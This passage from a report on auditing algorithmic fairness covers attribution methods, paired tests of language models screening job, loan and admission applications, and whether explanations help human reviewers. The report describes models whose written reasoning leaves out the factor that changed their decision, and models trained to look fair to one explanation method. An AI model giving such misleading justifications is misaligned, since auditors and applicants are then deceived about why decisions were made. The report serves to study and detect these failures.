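Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. The developer trains several models that differ only in their random choices, averages each input's attribution across them, and reports a tie where the difference between two inputs is too small to distinguish from chance. The lender would report that postcode and income are jointly the main factors.

The number of models required depends on how close the inputs are. Let Δ be the difference between their average attributions and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To keep the chance of the wrong order at 5%, the developer needs about

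M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of σ, the number is about 120.

In experiments on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which pairs of features swapped order from 18.7% to 3.7%. The rate can fall more slowly on real data. For two measurements of breast tumours with a correlation of 0.98, it was 45% with one model and still 30% with 25. Caraker and colleagues report that it reached zero with 50, but they trained only 50 models in all, so they could probably calculate only one such average.

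Training 25 models costs about 25 times as much as training one. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only if some pairs look unstable. Access is a larger obstacle for outside auditors, because retraining requires the training data and the developer's software, which few vendors share.

The average attributions across models trained in the same way show which inputs such models tend to rely on. This is useful for judging a lender's development process or choosing which inputs to investigate. But the average may not explain why the deployed model rejected a particular applicant, because that model may rely on postcode far more than the average suggests. To explain a rejection, the auditor should report the deployed model's own attributions and note which are likely to change after retraining.

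### Comparing attributions across groups

Attributions are much more useful to an auditor who knows which group each person belongs to. In the first lending example, the average attribution for postcode is +0.15 in group A and −0.15 in group B, a difference of 0.30. The difference for income is 0.04. These two differences make up the whole gap of 0.34, so postcode accounts for 88% of it and is the input the lender has to justify or replace.

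The comparison can also uncover something that outcomes hide. Suppose the same lender, with the same formula, operates in another city:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average postcode value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average income value | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mean score | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average attribution to postcode | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Average attribution to income | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The groups have equal mean scores, and if their scores are similarly spread, their selection rates are equal too. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss that group B loses points for where its members live and makes them up with higher incomes.

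*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test for this situation, the Equal Treatment Inspector. The auditor calculates Shapley values for everyone and trains a second model to predict each person's group from those values alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the auditor concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if the outcome rates are identical.

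That conclusion is too strong if "differently" means "unfairly". In a linear model, an attribution is the input rescaled, so the Inspector will succeed whenever the groups differ in an input that the model uses. In a model for hiring drivers, it would detect a difference in driving licences as readily as a difference in postcodes. A positive result is good evidence that some input acts as a proxy, but it doesn't show whether the organisation has a legitimate reason to use that input.

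Popoola and Sheppard partly solve this problem with a narrower standard, which requires explanations to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same task-relevant inputs. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and are both approved, but debt counts more heavily against one and income counts more in favour of the other. A model could still meet this standard if one group of drivers had more licence holders than another. However, someone has to decide which inputs are relevant, and a lender could excuse most of the gap between groups by declaring postcode relevant.

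They also argue that no explanation calculated after training, from a model's observed behaviour alone, can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Fairness in their sense depends on what would happen if a person's group were different, and observed data can't show that without assumptions about what causes what. The comparison is still useful for finding problems, which is how the lender used it above.

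### Models that are their own explanation

Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The lender's formula is simple enough that anyone can read its weights, so an auditor doesn't have to test whether an approximation is faithful or reconcile conflicting results from LIME and SHAP. If the group averages are available, the auditor can calculate exactly how much each input contributes to a gap between groups.

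Even a simple model's attributions can change when it is retrained. The Lasso, a common way to limit the number of inputs in a linear model, tends to keep one input from a correlated set and drop the others. Caraker and colleagues point out that this makes the imbalance in attribution as extreme as possible, since the input that is kept gets all of the attribution and the others get none. A bank could truthfully state that its model ignores postcode, then retrain it on slightly different data and find that the new model uses postcode and ignores income.

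Nor does a readable model have to be a fair one, as Amsterdam's pilot showed.

### An experiment with hate speech detectors

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems and small examples. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measures how well attributions work in practice for three tasks: finding individual biased predictions, choosing the fairest of several models, and reducing bias during training. The models decided whether online comments were hate speech. They included BERT, a small language model trained to do this, and Qwen3-4B, a larger one that the researchers only prompted.

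The researchers measured bias by replacing words that identified a group, such as "black" or "Muslim", with words for another group and recording how much the model's predicted probability changed. They calculated attributions for the original comment with 16 variants of common explanation methods and recorded the largest attribution to any identity word. If attributions are a good guide to bias, swapping identity words should change the prediction most in comments where those words have large attributions.

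This was generally true for the better methods. Removing a word and measuring the change in the output worked best for BERT, while methods based on the size of the gradient worked best for Qwen3-4B. When the researchers ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about race-related comments by a gradient method, swapping the identity words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Methods that also tried to estimate the direction of each word's effect did considerably worse.

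Asking a language model to judge the predictions was less reliable. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of the 4,000 as biased, and swapping the words affected those 86 less than the rest. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399, and swapping the words changed those by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others. The larger model did better than chance but much worse than the simple gradient ranking.

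The success of attributions here is not very surprising, because removing an identity word is similar to replacing it with another, so the two measurements should agree. Both also require a list of identity words, and an auditor who has one could run the replacement test directly. The experiment did not cover the harder case in which a model infers group membership from inputs that nobody thought to list.

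Attributions were a poor guide for choosing between models. The researchers ranked ordinary and bias-corrected versions of each model by their average reliance on identity words in one set of comments, then compared that ranking with the results of the word-swapping test on another set. No explanation method consistently did as well as running the word-swapping test on the first set, which also usually takes less computation. The researchers suspect that correcting for bias changes the attributions, so scores from different models are no longer comparable. Neither approach predicted better than chance how the models ranked on differences between groups in accuracy or error rates. A company that wants the fairest of several models should therefore measure fairness directly, on data as close as possible to what the model will process in use.

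For the third task, the researchers added a penalty to the training process:

total loss = prediction loss + α × reliance on identity words

A larger α makes the model rely less on identity words. The penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false negative rates (the share of hateful comments the model missed) and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. An earlier study had found that such penalties could make fairness worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their choosing α by balancing accuracy against fairness, whereas the earlier researchers had considered only accuracy.

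Training a model to have low attributions could also teach it to look fair without being fair. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the search for biased predictions on the corrected models. Methods that remove words still worked, as did most methods based on gradient size. Attention-based explanations, which use the weights a language model assigns to each word, became much less informative, especially when the penalty was based on attention. An auditor should therefore ask which explanation method the developer trained against, and use a different one.

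## Testing language models that explain their own decisions

An employer can also give each application to a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model reads the whole application rather than a fixed list of inputs, so its decision can depend on details nobody thought to record, such as a hobby or a turn of phrase, and an auditor can't exclude such a detail by deleting a column. The model can also write out its reasons in a chain of thought. These reasons are easy to trust because they read like a recruiter's notes, but they can omit whatever changed the decision. The auditor can look for the missing factor by changing one detail of an application and checking whether the decision changes.

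### Comparing pairs of applications

In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, much as social scientists send matched résumés to human employers. Suppose the company submits each of 200 old applications twice, once with a man's first name and once with a woman's.

| | Woman's version advances | Woman's version fails |
|---|---|---|
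| Man's version advances | 84 | 21 |
| Man's version fails | 9 | 86 |

The model advances 105 of the men's versions and 93 of the women's, a gap of six percentage points. In 170 pairs the two decisions agree, so those pairs give no sign of which name the model favours. McNemar's test uses only the other 30. If the name made no difference, each of the 30 would be as likely to favour the man as the woman. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man's version advances, and c the number in which only the woman's does. The test statistic is

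χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (12 − 1)² / 30 = 4.03

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result is statistically significant. It would not have been significant under the two-proportion z-test, which gives a z of only 1.2 for selection rates of 52.5% and 46.5%. That test treats the 400 versions as 400 different people, so it allows for differences between them that pairing removes.

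Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on a much larger scale, with 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points (χ² ≈ 186).

### Searching for factors that the reasoning omits

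An auditor who tests only names will learn only about names. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other factors, and looked in particular for those that change decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader, without seeing any of the tested model's decisions.
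2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third discards factors whose edits also change something else. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A further model reads the reasoning in the pairs whose decisions differ. If more than 30% of these pairs cite the factor as a reason, the procedure drops it, because the tested model is open about using it. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.
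5. McNemar's test decides which of the remaining factors are significant. The 5% threshold is divided by the number of factors, to limit false alarms.

In a test, the procedure found 34 of 40 biases that one model had been instructed to apply and hide. In the six it missed, the software that reads the model's reasoning wrongly concluded that the model had cited the factor behind the bias.

They then tested seven models released between March and November 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. They used real résumés and synthetic loan and university applications. The table gives the size of the unmentioned effects in percentage points.

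| Task | Applications | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring for a software job | 1,336 | 2.8 to 5.1, in five models | 2.7 to 5.1, in five models |
| Loan approval | 2,500 | 1.5 to 2.8, in five models | 2.0 to 6.0, in two models |
| University admission | 1,500 | 2.6 to 6.0, in three models | 2.6 to 5.8, in four models |

Every effect in the table favoured women or minorities. In hiring, the racial effects favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that developers who train models not to disadvantage marginalised groups may have overcorrected. The consistent direction of the effects is a little less impressive than it looks, because many of them come from testing the same attribute with different wording, such as a changed pronoun and a changed first name.

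The published 95% confidence intervals for a third of the effects include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that these effects are significant. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. The z-test missed the effect in the example above for the same reason.

### Same finances, different reasons

One of the loan applications shows how the model's stated reasoning can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 read two versions that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for rejecting one was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, but it approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7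 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision changed.

In another pair, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the same model flagged the income as exceptionally high for a janitor and possibly fraudulent. When it described him as African American, the model rated the income as strong and approved the loan. An auditor who read only the first response would probably find it sensible, because the income is unusual for a janitor, and would need to compare it with the second to see the problem.

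Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, and they treat each shift as something to investigate further, not as a finding of discrimination. Whether a shift is unfair depends on the task. Both Gemma models, for example, were more likely to approve loans for applicants who wrote formally or in flawless English, a preference that a lender would struggle to justify. An employer hiring a copywriter could easily justify favoring applicants who write that way.

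The procedure also leaves out factors that a model regularly cites in its explanations, however large their effects. English proficiency shifted hiring decisions by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the procedure dropped it because 79% of the relevant responses cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases partly because its responses so often mentioned applicants' demographics. An auditor therefore needs the full list of significant factors as well as the list of unmentioned ones.

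### Biases that appear only in realistic tests

A model can pass a paired test but fail when the auditor adds details that a real employer would include. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of résumés that differed in signs of race or sex, with instructions not to discriminate. At first, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the instructions against bias, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

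The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page. They had suspected that these phrases caused the gaps.

Asking for reasons had unpredictable effects. With Meta's description and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10%. This last test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and found that asking for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An audit of a model that explains its decisions therefore doesn't show how the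 same model behaves when it answers only yes or no.

The reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its reasoning acknowledged race or sex. They suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs to reason step by step to reach an answer. A model can decide on a résumé without that reasoning and then write a plausible justification.

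### Changing the model instead of the instructions

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried altering how the model represents race and sex internally. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the activations vary with race. They then adjusted every activation v as the model read an application:

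v′ = v − (v·u − m) × u

Here v·u is v's position along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, every activation moves to 2, so this direction no longer distinguishes the groups. The researchers did the same for sex.

The adjustment reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, though the researchers had found the direction using other texts, in which names or explicit statements indicated race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma 3.

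This is much better evidence than a promise that the model has instructions to be fair. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Google doesn't have. The tests also covered only Black and White applicants and only men and women, and most tests included no detailed job description.

### When models refuse to answer

Many fairness tests consist of direct questions about groups, such as which of two people is more likely to be a criminal, and count a refusal as a fair answer. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found that models which refuse such questions can still favour some groups over others, and that the refusals hide this bias. They cite an earlier finding that GPT-4, released in 2023, refused 98% of the questions in BBQ, a widely used test of this kind. A score based on the other 2% is weak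 evidence of how the model would rank job applicants, because a model that screens applicants has to choose. An auditor should report refusals separately and test the model on the decisions it will make in use.

### Equal decisions with unequal reasons

The stated reasons can also differ between groups when the decisions do not. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They made a copy of each that kept the finances but replaced the neighbourhood details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models of the 2024 generation approved or denied each version and picked reasons for denial from a standard list.

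Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. This is the opposite direction from the hiring tests. It may be because the prompts gave the neighbourhood's minority share but no credit score, so the models relied on the neighbourhood more than they otherwise would.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied the minority-neighbourhood and White-neighbourhood versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found very little. But in the comparison of Hispanic and White neighbourhoods in New York, when it denied both versions of an application, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason as vague as "Other". A version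 of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the applications contained no information about credit.

Agarwal and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each reason as well as to the decisions, and other auditors could easily do the same. They also told the models to be fair and obey the law. With this instruction, the models used "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 comparisons, compared with 20 without it. They did not use each model's usual prompt format, which may have weakened the instruction.

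### Newer models and random variation

Results for old models are a poor guide to new ones. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one to favour White names and the only one to favour men. Most later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points (Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024), or showed no significant racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. However, the evidence for a change of direction depends on a single model from 2023.

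In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, both from the second half of 2026, on 572 CVs in 11 occupations. They gave each CV an extra line that named the applicant or stated their gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Neither model's scores or rankings differed significantly between groups.

The researchers also had the models score the unchanged CVs seven times, and the scores often differed between runs. They averaged the seven scores to make a shortlist of five for each job. A typical single run with GPT-6 Luna left out 30% of the people on these shortlists, and a typical run with GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. Changing the applicant's apparent group altered the shortlists about as much as, or less than, running the model again.

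Random variation of this kind can hide a real bias. In the paired test above, 21 pairs favoured the man and nine the woman. If the model's decisions also differed at random in 40 more pairs, 20 in each direction, the counts would be 41 and 29. χ² would fall to 121 / 70, or 1.7, and the result would no longer be significant, even though the name had the same effect as before. An auditor should therefore run each version several times and average the results, and should also run some identical pairs to measure the noise.

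Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text. Its scores hardly changed between runs, so the researchers could detect statistically significant differences between groups even though these were at most 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. The GPT-6 models may be just as biased, because differences this small would not be detectable in their scores. None of the three models did the task well. On a separate set of CVs with recorded judgments of fit, each ranked a suitable CV above an unsuitable one only 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

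### What paired tests miss

Some edits produce applications that few people would send. The loan application in the religion example paired the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and few CVs begin with a line stating the applicant's ethnicity. An edit can also change the result regardless of which group it indicates. When Ul Haq and colleagues tested another model, Laya, adding almost any line lowered a candidate by a place or two in the ranking. Auditors should therefore compare two edited versions with each other rather than comparing an edited version with the original.

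A real applicant's background also shows in more than one line of a résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from résumés written for jobs in Singapore and varied only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could still identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Across 18 models, résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men had better outcomes, and asking for a rationale made the disparities worse in some cases. A test that only swapped names would have missed these disparities, because the résumés had no names.

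In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words together on 2,484 résumés. The five models they tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. In a smaller experiment that separated the cues, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable. The rest came from wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A test limited to names would have underestimated the gap, but the fuller test is harder to interpret because an employer might value decisiveness in anyone.

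An audit's result also depends on which question the model is given. Gerszberg and colleagues found that the older models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most of them offered women less pay. An audit of interview decisions would have suggested a bias against men, while an audit of pay would have suggested a bias against women. The auditor therefore has to test both decisions if an employer uses the model for both.

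A paired test also cannot detect bias that a model has learned from old decisions and applies through a proxy. The earlier screener that rejected everyone with an employment gap would give the same decision whether the name was a man's or a woman's, so all its pairs would agree and it would pass McNemar's test. Only comparing selection rates among real applicants would reveal that it advanced far more men than women.

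A test of one model also can't show what happens when many employers use similar ones. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models released since 2025, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After this training, the models agreed with one another much more, probably because they had become better at judging skills and qualifications. But the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on age, race and sex. The training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants. A paired test on age could have found this bias in each model, but finding the people whom all ten rejected required running the same applicants through all of them.

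## Whether explanations help people notice unfair decisions

No paired test can cover every application a model will process, so many organisations leave the final decision to a person and show that person the model's explanation. This safeguard works only if the explanation helps people tell unfair decisions from fair ones. Many researchers have claimed that it does, but fewer have tested this.

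*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) collected claims from 175 articles that explainability improves fairness. Many were vague, didn't explain why the kind of fairness in question mattered, or overstated what explanation methods can do. One article described explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". A more recent survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), similarly states that explanations can uncover bias and thus "ensure" fair decisions, although someone still has to correct the bias. Deck and colleagues ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who benefits.

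How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. An auditor looks for a pattern across many decisions, a caseworker has to decide whether to override one recommendation, and an applicant wants to contest a decision or get a better one next time.

### Why one explanation cannot reveal a disparity

Suppose two companies use the earlier screener, which rejects everyone with an employment gap and advances everyone else. A woman rejected by either company gets the same faithful explanation, that she was rejected because of her employment gap. At the first company, 40% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have a gap, as before, so the impact ratio is 0.67. At the second, 25% of each sex has a gap, so the ratio is 1.00. She can't tell from her explanation whether the screener rejects women at a higher rate than men, because that disparity is a difference between groups and she has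 information about only one person.

A caseworker sees more cases, but often too few to tell whether a model is unfair. If the model decides in favour of three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is again 0.67, but a fair model would often produce that difference by chance.

### Overriding decisions that look biased

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people can tell which of a model's recommendations to override. They asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide, with a model's recommendation for each, whether the person was a professor or a teacher. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six matched gender stereotypes. The model mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors. Participants earned a small bonus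 for every correct answer.

One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two real models trained on different vocabularies. The two models agreed on all 14 biographies, so every participant saw the same recommendations with the same mistakes.

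| Highlighted words | Correct answers | Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | Gap between women and men in professors wrongly called teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | Not asked | 19.3 points |
| Job-related | 56.9% | 3.53 | Larger than with no highlights |
| Gendered | 58.0% | 2.54 | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the highlights did change how often people disagreed with the model. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-related. People who gave the model the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. But participants who thought the model less fair overrode more correct recommendations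 as well as more wrong ones. The model alone was right about eight of the 14 biographies (57.1%), and the overrides made little difference to accuracy in any of the three groups. Neither kind of explanation improved the balance between mistakes fixed and mistakes introduced.

Even so, the gap in the last column halved. This can happen without better judgment. Suppose reviewers start labelling five more of every 100 women professors as professors, but also five more of every 100 women teachers. The error rate for women professors falls by five points, which brings it closer to the men's, but the reviewers have made as many new mistakes as corrections. An organisation that tracked only the gap would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had learned to spot the model's errors.

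Job-related words had the opposite effect. Participants who saw these words highlighted corrected fewer of the mistakes about men than participants who saw no explanation. A vendor could exploit this by choosing an explanation method that highlights job-related words.

The experiment was a hard test because it left out biographies that were easy for the models, and its participants were not recruiters. Specialists might do better, particularly on files they know how to check. The experiment also isn't independent of the critical survey, since all three researchers behind it also worked on the survey.

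### When the model uses a proxy

A highlighted pronoun is easy to recognise as a sign of gender, but most proxies are less obvious. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared the two situations in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asking 350 participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took profiles from real loans and added either the applicant's gender or university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which served as a proxy for gender. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time.

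Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input counted for or against the applicant. After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants who had seen applicants' universities also learned which colleges were associated with women, while the others received only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the statistically significant changes in how fair participants rated the model and in the ratio of women to men they expected to repay.

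| Comparison | Gender shown: rated less fair? | Gender shown: ratio | University shown: rated less fair? | University shown: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | Yes | Fell | No | Fell |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | No | No change | No | No change |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, without explanations | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | No change |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | No | No change | Yes | Rose |
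| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, with explanations | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | Rose |

Explanations helped people notice when a model used gender openly, but not when it used a proxy for gender. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who did not, and noticing the bias did not stop them from following it.

Participants' written comments suggest why. Those without explanations relied on their own impressions of the colleges, while those with explanations tended to adopt the model's view. One participant with explanations wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges of similar rank. Another, who had been told about the bias, reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which explanations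 made people's decisions less fair even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions.

Disclosing which colleges were associated with women led participants to recognise the unfairness, but their decisions improved only if they could also see how much the college had counted against each applicant. This is the study's best evidence for combining explanations with group statistics. However, participants who had both explanations and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than those who had neither, although they were better at recognising the bias. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm the explanations had caused.

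Participants' decisions were still fairer on average than the model's in every condition, so human review did help. The study may also understate how much people resisted the model, because it counted a "neutral" answer as agreement and some participants who recognised the bias chose that answer. Everyone did the second round with a disclosure, so practice may explain part of the improvement, though disclosing the bias alone changed nothing among people without explanations.

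The study's accuracy measure is misleading for a different reason. Explanations made participants more accurate, and disclosures with explanations made them about 1% less accurate when the model used the proxy. But the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, to imitate a record of past discrimination. Participants who followed the bias therefore scored well, as a biased hiring screener does when an auditor tests it against prejudiced recruiters' decisions.

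### Telling reviewers about bias directly

An explanation can also describe possible bias instead of listing inputs. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish and Dix (2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of possible ethnic bias. Decisions made with the display were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than those people made alone.

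But the researchers had deliberately balanced the recommendations, so anyone who simply followed them would have made fairer decisions. Adding explanations to the same kind of recommendations improved fairness only marginally. The experiment supports showing reviewers fair recommendations, but it didn't test whether they would notice unfair ones.

An organisation can test its own reviewers by mixing past cases with known answers into their work. Suppose 50 of 200 recommendations are wrong. Without explanations, the reviewers override 20 of the wrong ones and 15 of the right ones, a net gain of five correct decisions. With explanations, they override 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, a net loss of 15. The number of overrides more than doubles, which could be mistaken for greater vigilance, but the decisions are worse overall. The organisation should also compare the override rates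 for wrong and right recommendations across groups of applicants, since reviewers may correct mistakes about men and miss the same mistakes about women.

### Helping an auditor find a pattern

An auditor doesn't need explanations to find out whether outcomes differ between groups, as some of the critics cited by Deck and colleagues point out, but they are useful for deciding which input to investigate. The auditor can compare attributions across groups, as in the lending example, and check every input for correlation with sex, neither of which the participants in Goyal and colleagues' first round could do.

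There is less evidence on what auditors gain from reading explanations one by one. In the hate speech study, Wang and colleagues gave six people 48 comments related to race, with explanations of how a model had classified them. The readers rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers then correlated these ratings with how much the prediction changed when they replaced words for one racial group with words for another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings tracked the measured bias perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

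| Explanation method | Correlation with measured bias | How easy to interpret (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each word, size of effect only | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Removing each word, with direction of effect | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| A version of SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient, size only | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient, with direction | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Readers found the gradient method's explanation easiest to interpret, but it was nearly useless to them, even though the method had been among the best when software did the searching. Auditors therefore shouldn't choose a method based on which one their staff like. Hiding the direction of each word's effect seemed to help, and four of the six readers said it did.

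These figures are weak support for the claim that explanations help people find bias. The researchers reported no ratings from people who saw the comments without explanations, and a comment's wording alone may suggest where a model will go wrong. The sample is also small. If each comment counts once, the 95% interval for the best method runs from about 0.17 to 0.64, so a larger study could easily change how the methods rank. For now, the case for using explanations in audits depends more on software that sorts thousands of them than on people reading a few.

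### Helping an applicant contest or change a decision

Some laws give applicants a right to an explanation, on the assumption that they can use it. An explanation could plausibly help an applicant contest a factual error. If it cites a five-year employment gap but she was out of work for only five months, she knows what to dispute. The explanation helps her much less in contesting discrimination, because she can't see how the system treated other applicants.

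Deck and colleagues found several proposals for what applicants' explanations should contain, but no adequate tests of them in practice. Most of the experiments they review on such explanations asked people how they felt. Some found that explanations made people feel better informed, while another found no effect. People also tended to call a decision unfair if it went against them, whatever explanation they received. In one experiment, explanations raised trust and perceived fairness even though the scenario presented the system as unfair. A company that measures satisfaction with its explanations may therefore be measuring how well they reassure people who have grounds to complain.

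The company making a decision usually also chooses the explanation for it. Deck and colleagues cite a proof that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is truthful. They also cite an experiment on how well explanations expose unfair treatment. It found that providers have an incentive to choose the least revealing explanation, because it attracts the fewest complaints.

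Applicants who want a different result next time need advice on what to change, which researchers call recourse. This advice can be accurate and still hide a disparity. The lender in the earlier example scored applicants as 0.6 × postcode + 0.4 × income and approved those who reached 0.5. An applicant with group B's average postcode value, 0.3, needs an income value of 0.8:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50

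With group A's average postcode value, 0.8, an income value of 0.05 is enough:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50

A letter telling the first applicant to raise her income to 0.8 would be accurate, but it would not show her that people in other neighbourhoods qualify with almost no income. An auditor could discover this by calculating the change each rejected applicant needs and comparing the groups, though the audited company can manipulate some methods of generating the advice to hide such differences.

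Equally good advice may help some groups more than others. Popoola and Sheppard point out that groups may differ in their ability to understand and act on explanations, and that no existing measure captures this. A lender could begin to measure it by showing real rejection letters to people from each group and asking what they would have to change to get the loan.

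## What legal compliance requires and how it is enforced

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to a regulator or sue, and the company then has to show that it obeyed the law. Some laws require specific steps, such as an audit or a notice, while under others liability depends on the effects of the company's decisions. A company can therefore complete every required step and still lose a discrimination case.

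### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

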